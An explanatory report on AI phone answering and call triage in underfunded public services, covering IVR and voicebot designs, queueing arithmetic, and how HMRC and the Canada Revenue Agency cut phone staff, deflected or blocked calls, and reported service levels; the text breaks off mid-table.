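# AI Phone Answering and Call Triage in Underfunded Public Services

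## How a public phone line works and where AI enters

Public agencies still do much of their work by telephone. People ring to ask why a refund is late, report a change of address, chase a benefit claim or get help in an emergency. The US federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), receives about 100 million calls a year, according to *Improving IRS Telephone Service* (2024), a study by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the independent office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers. Its UK counterpart, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), received 38 million in 2022-23, according to *Customer service* (2024) by the National Audit Office (NAO), the UK's public spending watchdog. For decades, these callers have had to go through a recorded menu before reaching staff.

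Agencies short of money or staff are now adding artificial intelligence to their phone menus. Some have installed voicebots, automated phone systems that recognise ordinary speech and reply by voice. Others use software for triage, which means sorting calls or cases by urgency or type to decide who or what handles them and in what order. Whether these systems replace staff, and how they affect callers, depends on how long calls last, what happens to people who hang up, and which calls the agency counts.

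### From dialling to resolution

Take an invented caller who has had a letter saying she owes tax. She dials, and an interactive voice response system (IVR) picks up. It plays announcements, offers choices by keypad or speech, and either gives her information or passes her on. Passing her on is harder than it sounds. The IRS has nearly 100 public lines and behind them more than 300 internal ones, each with staff for particular problems, as TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) describes. (TIGTA, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, audits the IRS.)

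Her call may end here. The IVR may read out her balance, and she may hang up satisfied. If the agency has decided that questions like hers should be handled online, she hears a message saying so and cannot speak to anyone. This is called a deflected call. If every line is busy, she reaches neither a person nor the automated service, which is called a blocked call.

If she gets further, the agency has to confirm who she is before discussing her account. A machine can do this by asking for a reference number and checking it against the record. She then waits in a queue, though some agencies offer to call her back instead. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) offers callbacks when it expects a wait of more than five minutes, and its phone system keeps the caller's place and redials her, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone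 Metrics* (2025). Software can also reorder the queue based on what callers said or what their files contain. If she hangs up before getting any service, her call is considered abandoned.

A call handler eventually answers. (Call centres usually say "agent", but that word now also means a kind of AI system.) Under IRS guidance, the call handler should greet the caller, ask questions, paraphrase her problem back to her, give a complete and accurate answer, and check that she has understood it. The call handler often has to look something up before answering. TIGTA's auditors listened to 200 recorded calls and found 106 holds. In calls with at least one hold, taxpayers spent more than nine minutes on hold on average, typically during this research. After the caller hangs up, the call handler still has to write notes or make a referral to another team. At HMRC, time with callers made up 62%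 of call-handling time in 2022-23.

AI can enter at any of these points to do one of three jobs. It can answer the caller in place of a call handler. It can route the call or rank the case, which leaves call handlers in place but determines who reaches one and when. Or it can help the call handler, for example by searching the guidance during that nine-minute hold or drafting the notes afterwards. One agency may use AI for several of these jobs at once. *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers both voicebots for routine questions and tools that sift tax data to help staff decide which tasks come first.

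The effect of a mistake depends on the AI's job. When it answers callers directly, a wrong answer misleads someone who may act on it. When it ranks calls, a mistake leaves a person waiting who has no way of knowing that software ranked her. When it makes suggestions on a call handler's screen, the handler has a chance to catch a mistake but may miss it.

### Menus, intent lists and language models

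The oldest kind of system is the scripted menu. Its designers write every branch in advance, so it behaves the same way every time but can't handle questions they didn't foresee. Callers pick the wrong branch because they don't know which department their problem belongs to. HMRC transferred about 9% of calls in 2023-24 because they had gone to the wrong team.

A second design lets the caller speak freely. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a classifier matches the text to the nearest item on a fixed list of purposes ("intents"), and the system plays the answer that staff have approved for that item. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the voicebot that the IRS put on its pandemic-payments line in May 2021 worked from a bank of frequently asked questions. SSA's newer question-and-answer bot has 74 of them. Such a system cannot make up a tax rule, but it can mishear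 the caller, or match a question to the wrong entry and give an accurate but irrelevant answer. It is also little help to a caller whose question has two parts or depends on circumstances the approved answer doesn't cover.

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce plausible continuations, and it composes a new reply each time. A voicebot built on one can follow a rambling explanation, ask a sensible question back, and use other software to look up or change an account. The agency can restrict the model to approved documents and actions, but it can no longer review in advance every sentence a caller might hear. Such a voicebot typically fails by giving a fluent but wrong answer, or by never carrying out an action the caller has confirmed.

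Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), published in July, tested voice systems on 3,300 simulated phone calls. About 98% of the calls connected, and the systems completed the caller's task in 63%, though individual systems ranged from 43% to 71%. In a harder test in September, *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), completion fell to between 17% and 45%. Systems skipped a confirmed action when the caller moved on to her next request, or stated the wrong policy limit. Street noise did no harm, but completion fell to 9% when a television was on in the room, because the systems mistook the broadcast for the caller and answered it.

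Speech itself may be part of the difficulty. *τ-Voice* (2026) compared text and voice systems on customer-service tasks. The best text model completed 85% of them, while the best voice system completed 51% with studio-quality sound and 38% with noise and varied accents. *IHBench* (2026), a newer test of how systems recover from interruptions, found smaller gaps. Six configurations of Google's Gemini did as well from audio as from text, while nine open-weight ones (models anyone can download) did about eight points worse from audio. None of these tests used real callers to a public agency, and scores in this field go out of date within months. The top scorer in *VAmoS Bench*, for example, ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

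Human call handlers also make mistakes. TIGTA judged that 52 of its 200 recorded calls, or 26%, fell short of good service. The faults included 22 instances of calls that dropped, or that the handler cut off or failed to transfer, and 14 of inaccurate information. The sample came from only five IRS lines, and none of these studies tested a voicebot and a call handler on the same set of real public enquiries, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures which is better.

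### Why agencies automate

The budget argument for reducing phone calls is that each one needs a paid person for its whole length and a website visit does not, so each call avoided should save staff time. In Nextgov's *It Costs Taxpayers $41 Per Phone Call To IRS* (2018), an IRS official put the average cost at about $41 for a call and $67 for a visit to an office. AAP's *Hold the phone calls digital services may save time* gives a rough Australian estimate of $2 for a digital contact, $15 for a phone call and $100 for an in-person contact. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that fully digitising public services could bring gains of more than £45 billion a year, partly from cheap digital channels.

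These averages are a poor guide to what an agency will save. They include hard calls, and avoiding an easy call saves only the few minutes it would have taken. The cost of digital services is also uncertain. The NAO found that HMRC had cost-per-transaction data for just six digital services, and that its comparisons between channels left out the up-front cost of building the systems.

Agencies also argue that voicebots take nobody's job because they answer calls that no one would otherwise have answered. In January 2024 HMRC estimated that, without further efficiencies or service changes, meeting demand and its public targets would require 4,150 more customer service staff than its budget allowed. Other agencies, including emergency call centres, may have posts they cannot fill.

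The two arguments need different tests. If automation is meant to save money, staffing should fall after automation has taken over the calls, and service should hold up. If it is meant to fill a gap, staffing should stay the same and waits should get shorter. An agency can start with the second argument and move to the first by promising to "free up" call handlers for complicated cases and then laying them off.

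### A short-staffed queue, in numbers

People easily underestimate how much difference a few call handlers make. Suppose a phone line receives 200 calls an hour, and each takes a call handler 15 minutes on average. The workload (calls answered multiplied by average handle time) is 50 staff-hours every hour. Fifty call handlers could keep up only if calls arrived in a perfectly even stream, which they never do.

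The standard tool for working out the wait is the Erlang C formula. Write N for the number of call handlers, a for the workload in staff-hours per hour (here 50) and h for the average handle time. The probability P that a caller has to wait at all is

P = X ÷ (S + X), where X = (a^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − a)

and S is the sum of a^k ÷ k! for every k from 0 to N − 1. The average wait over all callers is then

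P × h ÷ (N − a).

With 55 call handlers, P is 0.385 and the average wait is 1.15 minutes. With 51, P is 0.840 and the average wait is 12.6 minutes. Cutting staff by 7% makes the average wait nearly eleven times as long. Most of the increase comes from the drop in spare capacity, N − a, from five people to one, which means a chance burst of calls takes far longer to clear.

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, handle times follow an exponential distribution, and callers never hang up. Real callers do hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone behind them. This is partly why a real line with 51 call handlers would probably have a wait below 12.6 minutes. *Telephone Call Centers*, a standard academic tutorial by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, describes the behaviour of customers and employees as closely tied to a call centre's physical performance measures.

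Suppose a voicebot on the same invented line takes over 20% of the calls, or 40 an hour, and these are easy ones that used to take staff 5 minutes each. That removes 200 of the 3,000 minutes of work arriving each hour. Staff then handle 20% fewer calls, but their workload falls by only 6.7%, to about 46.7 staff-hours per hour. The remaining 160 calls average 17.5 minutes, although no call handler has slowed down. HMRC's calls have become longer, though the NAO could not say how much of the increase came from the removal of easy calls.

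The Erlang C formula, on the same assumptions, gives the following waits:

| Situation | Calls per hour | Average handle time | Call handlers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed, no voicebot | 200 | 15 min | 55 | 1.2 min |
| Short-staffed, no voicebot | 200 | 15 min | 51 | 12.6 min |
| Voicebot takes the easy calls, staff unchanged | 160 | 17.5 min | 51 | 1.7 min |
| Voicebot takes the easy calls, three posts go | 160 | 17.5 min | 48 | 10.3 min |

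A voicebot that removes only a fifteenth of the work can greatly shorten the wait on a phone line close to overload. But if the agency then cuts three posts, most of the old wait returns. If the well-staffed agency assumes that 20% fewer calls means 20% less work and goes from 55 call handlers to 44, it will have too few people for the 46.7 staff-hours of work that arrive each hour, and the queue will grow until callers give up.

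### What the usual measures count

Agencies judge their phone lines by a few measures, most of them standard in call centres. Each measure leaves something out, and automation tends to increase how much it leaves out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | Mean time the agency counts as waiting before a call handler answers | Time in the menu; callers who gave up or met a busy line |
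| Handle time | Talk, holds and work after the call | Whether the caller will have to ring again |
| Service level | Share of calls answered within a set time, by common standard 80% in 20 seconds | How long the rest waited; often, calls that ended before the queue |
| Abandonment rate | Calls that end before the caller gets service | Why the caller left; at some agencies, those who left quickly or in the menu |
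| Occupancy | Share of call handlers' time that calls take up | Everything about the caller's experience |
| Satisfaction score | Survey answers after the call | Callers who got no survey or ignored it |
| First-contact resolution | Share of callers whose problem one contact settled | Usually, anyone who never reached a call handler |
| Calls handled by automation | Calls recorded as served without a call handler | Whether the caller's problem was solved |

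Agencies can use the same term for different measures. When the Taxpayer Advocate Service asked American state tax agencies for their service levels, Florida's revenue department gave the share of calls answered within 20 seconds, while Iowa's used five minutes and Arizona's used 15 minutes. Utah's excludes callers who hang up in the first 30 seconds of queuing. Definitions of waiting time vary too. HMRC's published waits leave out the automated messages at the start, which lasted around three minutes a call in the winter of 2023-24, and SSA records no waiting time for a caller who accepts its first offer of a callback.

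Which calls an agency counts can affect its reported answer rate more than how it handles them. The IRS's headline measure, "level of service", was 87.6% for its main account lines in the 2024 filing season, while call handlers answered 32.1% of the calls the agency received. Both figures are correct, but the headline measure excludes callers whose calls end before they join a queue, and it covers only some of the agency's lines. It is also higher during filing season because the IRS moves employees from other work onto the phones. Accounting Today's *IRS inaccurately reported short wait times* gives monthly figures for the same lines of 92% in January 2024 and 48% in June. The article covers a TIGTA audit, *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times Do Not Fully Reflect* (2025), which says that these measures do not fully reflect the taxpayer experience.

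The last measure in the table is the most important one for automation. Suppose the caller with the tax letter chooses "balance due", listens to a recording and hangs up. She may have learned what she needed, or she may have found the recording irrelevant and gone to the website, written a letter or decided to try again on Monday. The phone system's log looks much the same in every case, showing that she made a choice, heard a reply and never reached a call handler. A count of such calls therefore shows how they ended but not whether callers got what they needed. For a time, until April 2025, SSA counted menu responses instead of calls, so one caller who picked two options appeared as two calls.

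Asking callers would help, but SSA's post-call survey goes only to people who have spoken to an employee. HMRC has tried a better test, which it calls digital containment. HMRC checks whether people who use an online service call one of its main helplines within seven days. In 2023, 97% of its app users did not call. The NAO accepted this as progress but noted that the measure cannot show whether those people wrote in instead or whether the service had fully resolved their query. Some probably had no problem to resolve, since people open a tax app for many reasons.

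First-contact resolution comes closest to measuring what callers care about, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) wants the definition of success to include it, along with accurate information. Three of the state operations it surveyed earlier reported rates between 77% and 92%. The IRS had no such measure in 2024, though it was developing one by the time of TIGTA's audit. In a 2017 survey, 38% of taxpayers could not settle their problem in their first call to the IRS, which suggests that a count of "answered" calls can include many that leave the caller's problem unresolved.

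### Failure demand

People whose problems are unresolved tend to call again. The management thinker John Seddon named this "failure demand". GovMetric's *The astonishing cost of failure demand* gives his definition as demand that arises from "a failure to do something or do something right for the customer". Late refunds, unclear letters and websites that stop working halfway through a form all cause calls. The UK environment department, Defra, estimates that 60% of its contact-centre calls come from broken or unclear digital routes.

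HMRC put failure demand at 72% of its calls in 2023-24, up from 65% in 2018-19. Its definition includes calls caused by callers' own mistakes and calls from people chasing progress before HMRC has missed any deadline, so the 72% is not a measure of HMRC's errors. HMRC also expects the share to rise as simple transactions move online, because the calls that remain are the ones about problems. Calls get longer for the same reason.

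Deflection can add to this. In the invented example, the voicebot saved 200 minutes of work an hour by taking 40 five-minute calls. Suppose one in three of those callers did not get what they needed and rang back, and their second calls averaged 15 minutes because they now also had a complaint or a missed deadline to discuss. Those 13 or so calls would take up all 200 minutes saved. If half of the callers rang back, the agency would be worse off than before it bought the voicebot, but its records would still show automation handling 40 calls an hour.

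Backlogs of letters and claims also lead to more calls. Many agencies use the same staff to answer the phones and process this paperwork. When the phone queue lengthens, managers move people to the phones, the letters wait, and the people who sent them start calling. Automation can also help by removing the reason for these calls. Tax Adviser, a magazine for the UK tax profession, reported an estimate from the Chartered Institute of Taxation that a system for tracking the progress of a case could save HMRC 1.7 million hours of call handlers' time a year. That looks high, because HMRC's call handlers spent about 4.1 million hours on all calls in 2023-24, and HMRC could identify only 13% of calls as chasing progress, though that figure is a minimum. But preventing even 13% of calls would save a worthwhile amount of time, and HMRC would not need to deflect those callers.

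## The UK tax authority: cutting phone staff before callers moved online

Twice in ten years, HMRC has planned to run its phone lines with far fewer people because it expected callers to go online. In 2014 it made the cuts, and the service collapsed. In 2024 it announced that it would close one of its main helplines for half of every year, then withdrew the plan a day later. The service has since recovered enough for HMRC to meet its call-answering target in 2025-26, for the first time since 2017-18, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). That recovery came before HMRC's new AI phone system went live.

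### The first round of cuts

Between 2010-11 and 2014-15, HMRC cut the staff of its personal tax operation from 26,000 to 15,000 and reduced its costs by £257 million. It planned to manage with fewer people by automating more of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages, and by moving taxpayers to cheaper online services. The National Audit Office's *The quality of service for personal taxpayers*, published in 2016, found that HMRC had maintained or improved its service up to 2013-14.

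HMRC introduced automated telephony and paperless tax returns, but demand for telephone advice did not fall. It still let 5,600 personal tax staff go in 2014-15 to stay within its budget. That year it handled 71% of attempts to reach a call handler and met its 80% target in only ten weeks of the year. Over the next seven months, average waits tripled. People calling about Self Assessment, the UK's system of annual tax returns, waited an average of 47 minutes in the week of the October 2015 deadline for paper returns. HMRC hired 2,400 people for the taxes helpline that autumn, and by the January deadline for online returns, the average wait for Self Assessment callers was five minutes.

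To keep calls moving in 2014-15, HMRC had also taken staff off correcting PAYE records, and unresolved discrepancies in those records rose from 2.4 million to 4.6 million in a year. Of those 4.6 million, 3.2 million were high-priority cases in which someone might have paid the wrong tax.

The National Audit Office also calculated that the waits cost callers £97 million in 2015-16, up from £63 million in 2012-13, counting call charges and the value of their time. The increase was £4 for every £1 that HMRC saved on answering calls, so callers bore most of the cost of the phone cuts. The ratio implies that HMRC saved roughly £8.5 million a year on calls, so it does not show that the whole £257 million was a false economy. Amyas Morse, then head of the NAO, supported the move online but said HMRC "got their timing badly wrong".

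### Fewer calls, but longer ones

People opened HMRC's online tax accounts and app 199 million times in 2022-23, up from 62 million in 2016-17. If online services were replacing call handlers, the time staff spent on calls should have dropped sharply. Figures from the National Audit Office's May 2024 audit can be used to check whether it did.

| | 2019-20 | 2022-23 | 2023-24 (estimated from 11 months) |
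|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 45.4m | 38.3m | 36.5m |
| Calls deflected | 11.0m | 9.5m | 12.3m |
| Calls answered by call handlers | 26.3m | 20.5m | 16.3m |
| Average handle time | 11 min 24 s | 13 min 48 s | 15 min 4 s |
| Hours spent handling calls | 5.0m | 4.7m | 4.1m |
| Frontline customer service staff | 20,000 | 19,400 | 18,200 |

HMRC answered 26.3 million calls in 2019-20, averaging 11.4 minutes each, and 20.5 million in 2022-23, averaging 13.8 minutes each. Calls answered fell by 22%, but the average handling time rose by 21%, so total handling time fell by only about 6%, from 5.0 million hours to 4.7 million.

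If handle time had stayed at its 2019-20 level, those 20.5 million calls would have taken 3.9 million hours, so the longer calls cancelled about three-quarters of the time saved. Some of the increase in handle time came from automation taking the easy calls, but the NAO listed other possible causes. Call handlers may have become less efficient, and callers who had finally got through may have raised several problems at once. More people also had complicated tax affairs, such as several jobs. HMRC could not say how much each of these contributed.

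Online services were not the only reason calls fell. Over the same period, the government was moving people from tax credits, which HMRC ran, to Universal Credit, a benefit run by the Department for Work and Pensions. Calls and letters to HMRC about benefits and credits fell from 10.1 million in 2019-20 to 4.7 million in 2023-24. The transfer also accounts for most of the 9% fall in frontline staff. Staff numbers in personal tax, the largest customer service directorate, fell by only 4%. However, the number of income taxpayers grew by 10% between 2019-20 and 2022-23, so HMRC might have needed more staff without its online services, though the figures don't show how many more.

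Call-handling hours fell faster in 2023-24, to about 4.1 million, but by then HMRC was answering far fewer of the calls it received. The average wait was nearly 23 minutes, up from five in 2018-19. In 2022-23, call handlers spent 4.7 million hours on calls, while the public spent 7.0 million hours waiting to speak to someone, up from 3.2 million in 2019-20.

### What happened to callers sent online

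At first, HMRC's deflection messages only recommended the website, and callers could stay on the line. Later, HMRC began ending some calls after the message if it thought the caller could sort out the problem online. About a quarter of calls ended after a deflection message between 2018-19 and 2022-23, and about a third did in 2023-24.

HMRC could not follow a person from the phone line to the website, so it did not know whether these callers solved their problems. Only 28% of people who heard a deflection message were satisfied, compared with 63% of those who spoke to a call handler. This is weak evidence about whether the website helped, because people who have just been refused a conversation will probably give a low score even if the website then solves their problem.

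In November 2023 the auditors put 53 common tax questions to HMRC's digital assistant, a chatbot that directs people to guidance pages. The chatbot recognised only 34 of the questions, and the auditors could fully resolve 51% of all 53 with it. For the rest, which included questions about tax on several jobs and on income from abroad, a taxpayer would probably have needed a call handler. In 20 of the unresolved cases, the chatbot did not say where to get more help, although HMRC said it could pass people to a webchat when staff were available.

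The auditors then searched HMRC's ordinary online guidance for answers to the same questions and resolved 79% of them. The chatbot did worse than the pages it was supposed to help people find. The auditors chose the questions as illustrations, so the chatbot's 51% does not estimate how often it works for the public. But the result fits with HMRC's 2022 survey, in which 69% of people who had used both the phone and online services said they had called because they could not resolve their issue online.

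HMRC's main phone target excludes deflected callers and covers only people who listen to the automated messages and then choose to speak to someone. In 2023-24 call handlers answered about 16.3 million calls, 4.9 million callers gave up in the queue and 3.0 million got a busy message. The answered calls were 67% of this 24.2 million total, which matches the rate HMRC published for the first 11 months of that year. Including the 12.3 million deflected calls lowers the rate to 45%. An agency judged on the first figure can improve it by deflecting more people.

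### The helpline closures

In 2023 HMRC began closing lines altogether. It shut the Self Assessment helpline for three months that summer, on two working days' notice, and moved 350 people to other work. It also closed its VAT registration helpline for good.

The evidence for the VAT closure is stronger than for the Self Assessment closure. VAT registration times fell from 40 working days to 20 by September, and a business that gets its VAT number sooner has less reason to call about it. HMRC found that the Self Assessment closure had not reduced the number of returns filed or the tax paid. But its evaluation relied on comparing survey scores from before and during the change, and satisfaction fell. The National Audit Office noted that HMRC had not checked how well the online alternatives helped people submit accurate returns, or what happened to people who could not get help. Organisations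 that advise vulnerable taxpayers reported large increases in calls to their own helplines. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group pointed out in its *Public Accounts Committee inquiry* (2024) that people who cannot afford a tax adviser rely on HMRC to get their tax right.

HMRC pressed on because it was short of money. In 2022 the government had raised the annual savings it wanted from HMRC's customer service by 2024-25 from £75 million to £149 million. HMRC was already struggling to keep up. In 2023-24 it spent an extra £36 million on about 1,000 temporary staff to answer phones and letters, and £20 million of that came from its transformation budget, which was meant for modernising HMRC.

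HMRC planned to cut its frontline workforce by 14% in 2024-25, after cutting it by 9% over the previous four years. By January 2024 it had chosen 26 further measures to bring the number of staff it needed closer to the number it could afford. Closing and restricting phone lines would save about 520 posts. HMRC expected a significant number of other savings to come from telling people about existing online services, and few from improving those services. It forecast that even if everything worked, only 65% to 70% of people who wanted to speak to a call handler would get through.

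In March 2024 HMRC announced that it would close the Self Assessment helpline from April to September every year, open the VAT helpline only five days a month, and stop taking calls about refunds on the PAYE helpline. Critics said that the online services could not do what callers needed, and HMRC halted the plan one day after announcing it. But its budget was still based on having fewer staff, and at the end of April the Treasury had not decided whether to pay for more. The government then gave HMRC an extra £51 million. Portfolio Adviser's *‘Damning’ report says HMRC has damaged trust in the tax system* contrasts this funding with the agency's continuing poor results.

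### Was the poor service deliberate?

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, published *HMRC Customer Service and Accounts* on 22 January 2025. Civil Service World reported that the committee was concerned that HMRC had "sought to degrade its telephone service to drive taxpayers to digital channels". HMRC answered 66.4% of attempts to reach a call handler in 2023-24, against a target of 85%.

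The MPs also criticised HMRC because its phone system cut off any caller who had been waiting for 70 minutes. This happened to 6,875 callers in 2022-23 and to 43,690 in the first 11 months of 2023-24. The callers got no warning, according to the BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service*.

Jim Harra, HMRC's chief executive, called the committee's claims "completely baseless" and said that waits had fallen by 17 minutes since April 2024. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, stood by them, replying that HMRC had answered about 85% of calls in October and November, but "only over a short period". Markson quotes his reply in *PAC chair defends criticism of HMRC’s customer service approach*.

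Each side was partly right. HMRC deliberately restricted its phone service, and one of its stated reasons for closing helplines was to encourage people to go online. There is much less evidence that it wanted long queues on the lines that stayed open. It had spent extra money on temporary staff to shorten them, and the NAO's figures show that it had too few staff for the calls it was getting. The difference affects what needs fixing, even if it hardly matters to someone who was cut off after waiting 70 minutes. A staff shortage requires more money or less demand, and a change of attitude would not have been enough.

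In April 2025 the government agreed that HMRC should give callers accurate waiting times, stop cutting them off and offer callbacks, according to Tax Journal's *Government response on HMRC customer service levels* (2025). Dunton (2025) reported in *HMRC rejects recommendations to improve customer service performance* that HMRC rejected several of the committee's other recommendations and again denied giving too little thought to the people who use its services.

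### What explains the recovery

HMRC's phone service has improved a great deal since then. The table below combines HMRC's own figures with those in *HMRC continues to miss performance targets* and *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026), both from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. The ease score is the percentage of people who found HMRC easy to deal with minus the percentage who did not.

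| | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | Target for 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reach a call handler that succeeded | 66.4% | 71.5% | 85.1% | 85% |
| Average speed of answer | 23 min 14 s | 18 min 38 s | 12 min 35 s | None |
| Customer satisfaction, all channels | 78.6% | 79.7% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Ease score, all channels | +59.2 | +62.2 | +61.8 | +65 |
| Post cleared within 15 working days | 76.3% | 76.9% | 79.4% | 80% |
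| Post cleared within 40 working days | 88.9% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 95% |

HMRC missed all four of its other customer service targets in 2025-26, two of them only narrowly (Tax Adviser, *HMRC data shows mixed results*, 2026). It missed the ease target even though that target was lower than the previous year's +70. Satisfaction and ease both fell slightly while phone service improved a lot. Online users outnumber callers and heavily influence those scores, so the scores may hide a real gain among callers. Both were slightly worse in the newest figures, for April to July 2026, with satisfaction at 78.0% and ease at +58.8 (HMRC, 2026).

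The improvement was also uneven across helplines. Between 2023-24 and the first eight months of 2025-26, the average wait on the Self Assessment line fell from 37 minutes to 17, but on the line for employers it rose from 22 minutes to 27. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, gave these figures in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2026).

HMRC gives two reasons for the better phone service. People had less need to call, partly because online services and guidance had improved, and extra funding let HMRC put more call handlers on the phones. It does not say how much each contributed, but the timing suggests that staffing mattered more. HMRC answered only 57.5% of attempts to reach a call handler in April to June 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Answers More Calls, Lags in Written Responses* (2025), and 85% in the last three months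 of that year. The rate fell to 75.2% in January to March 2025, HMRC's busy season, before rising again. Online habits rarely change enough in six months to explain the rise during 2024, but an overloaded queue can shrink quickly when an agency adds staff, as HMRC's did in the winter of 2015-16 after it hired 2,400 people.

Online use grew in 2025-26. The HMRC app had 7.6 million users, up from 5.9 million a year earlier, and the share of all interactions that were digital or automated rose from 76.2% to 78.0%. But HMRC estimates that its online services or guidance could have resolved around two-thirds of the calls its staff handled in 2025-26, about the same as its 66% estimate for 2023-24. If online services had been the main cause of the recovery, that share should have fallen. The closure of tax credits in April 2025, a change unrelated to technology, also removed some demand.

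HMRC's average workforce, excluding its property valuation agency, grew from about 61,100 to 64,000 in 2025-26, but the increase includes new compliance and debt staff. Without a separate count of call handlers and an up-to-date count of deflected calls, nobody outside HMRC can repeat the workload calculation for the year it met its target.

### The AI that is on its way

AI cannot have contributed much to the 2025-26 results. During the year HMRC piloted software that summarises calls as they happen, so that call handlers can spend less time writing notes, and gave staff 28,000 licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The larger change is a new contact-centre system, which HMRC announced in May 2026 and describes as "AI-enabled". It will go live in phases from 2026-27, alongside a new customer records system. HMRC wants the two systems to link phone, webchat and other channels, and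 to send each person to the right call handler or to automated help. If this works, it could reduce misdirected calls, which waste staff time.

HMRC has used one kind of AI on its phone lines since January 2017, when it introduced Voice ID. Callers repeat a set phrase, and the system confirms who they are from the sound of their voice. This can shorten the security questions at the start of a call, but it doesn't help answer the caller's question. In May 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ordered HMRC to delete the voice records of about five million people because HMRC had not obtained their explicit consent. HMRC kept the system for callers who had agreed to it.

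The government plans to replace its simpler chatbots with GOV.UK Chat, which uses a large language model to answer questions based on the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service, which is building it with help from HMRC, reported in January 2024 that nearly 70% of users in a first pilot had found the answers useful, but that the answers were not accurate enough for a government website. Models have improved enormously since then, so that result is a poor guide to how the chatbot would perform today. HMRC's latest annual report describes GOV.UK Chat's purpose but gives no accuracy rate. The auditors' test of 53 questions would be easy to repeat on GOV.UK Chat, and would show whether it can handle the questions about second jobs and foreign income that the older chatbot could not.

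### When to cut staff

The Treasury argues that moving people online also helps those who stay on the phone. Lord Livermore said in his written answer that wider use of online services frees call handlers to help people who have complex problems or cannot use the internet. The government set aside £500 million in 2025 to make HMRC a "digital-first" organisation, according to Westminster Brief's *HMRC Customer Service* (2025).

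Child Benefit, a payment to families with children, is the best example in the argument's favour. HMRC put claims online in 2023 after spending about £6 million on the new system. The time from application to payment fell from around 20 days to three in the simplest cases, and parents made 79% of claims online between June 2023 and March 2024. People who knew the benefit well led the project and designed the system for complicated cases first. HMRC has usually built its online services for the simplest cases, so people with harder problems end up phoning.

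The National Audit Office accepts that online services can be quicker and cheaper, but in 2024 it recommended that HMRC plan staff cuts only after an online improvement has taken effect and HMRC can estimate the benefit with confidence. Both times, HMRC had instead started from a budget and then looked for enough online demand to justify it.

HMRC now intends to make at least 90% of its interactions digital or automated by 2029-30 and to meet its phone target every year until then. It has also promised efficiency savings of £1.02 billion across the whole organisation between 2025-26 and 2028-29. Under the NAO's rule, HMRC could not count on any of those savings coming from phone staff until it had shown that they were spending fewer hours on calls, and that this was not because callers were failing to get through.

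## Canada's tax agency: blocked calls, deflected calls and a tested chatbot

HMRC's phone target excludes the callers HMRC deflects. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), which collects taxes and pays benefits, once protected its own target by blocking more than half of all calls. People rang its call centres 53.5 million times between March 2016 and March 2017. The CRA blocked 28.9 million of those calls, giving callers a busy signal or a message to try the website or ring back later. These figures come from *Call Centres* (2017), an audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, which examines federal spending for Parliament.

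The CRA had promised that callers would wait no more than two minutes to speak to someone 75% to 80% of the time, depending on the line. A traffic team at each call centre watched the queue. When the average wait approached two minutes, the team blocked new calls or sent them to the automated service. Blocked calls never joined the queue, so they could not count against the promise. The CRA told the auditors that people would rather hear a busy signal than wait a long time, but it had not asked callers whether this was true.

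Many people redialled, so the 53.5 million calls came from 6.8 million phone numbers, and callers made three or four attempts a week on average. Call handlers answered 17.0 million calls, or 32%. Another 7.6 million went to the automated service, but callers hung up in less than a minute on 5.3 million of these, which the auditors counted as unanswered. In 2015-16 the CRA blocked 68% of its calls, compared with 44% at the tax agency in the United States, 27% in the UK and 5% in Australia.

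### From busy signals to deflected calls

The CRA moved to a new phone system in November 2018 and almost stopped blocking calls. From 2019-20 it also set a much weaker target, to answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes instead of 80% within two minutes. The old target had meant little while the CRA was turning away most callers, and the auditors had suggested longer maximum waits to let more callers in.

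Even so, the CRA met the weaker target only once in the next six years, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (October 2025).

| | Call handlers | Calls answered within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-20 | 3,517 | 43% |
| 2020-21 | 5,323 | 33% |
| 2021-22 | 7,186 | 54% |
| 2022-23 | 7,782 | 70% |
| 2023-24 | 5,837 | 49% |
| 2024-25 | 4,547 | 18% |

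By the end of May 2025 the CRA had 3,530 call handlers, and in June it answered 5% of calls within 15 minutes. Some of the drop in staff since March may be seasonal, because the March count was taken during the tax-filing season and the May count after it. The longer decline, a loss of 42% of call handlers in two years, isn't seasonal.

Staff numbers only partly explain the results in the table. The CRA did better in 2019-20 with 3,517 call handlers than it did five years later with 4,547, partly because the average call grew from about 10 minutes to 16. At 16 minutes a call, 4,547 people can answer about as many calls as 2,840 people could at 10 minutes.

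In autumn 2024, as the queue grew, the CRA went back to deflecting calls to its automated service. *太离谱！CRA竟给纳税人提供错误信息，逾三分之一来电无人接* (2026), an article from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, summarizes the annual report of the taxpayers' ombudsperson, whose office handles complaints about the CRA. According to that summary, the CRA diverts calls once the average wait passes 30 minutes. If so, deflection caps the wait by keeping people out of the queue, much as blocking did in 2017, but the cap is now 30 minutes instead of two, and callers hear recorded information instead of a busy signal.

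### What the automated service took over

The CRA deflected 8.6 million calls in 2024-25, up from 1.4 million the year before. In April 2025, when most tax returns are due, it deflected more than 4 million. The table gives the auditors' figures for the rest of the calls. Its last row is the number of calls answered multiplied by handle time.

| | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|
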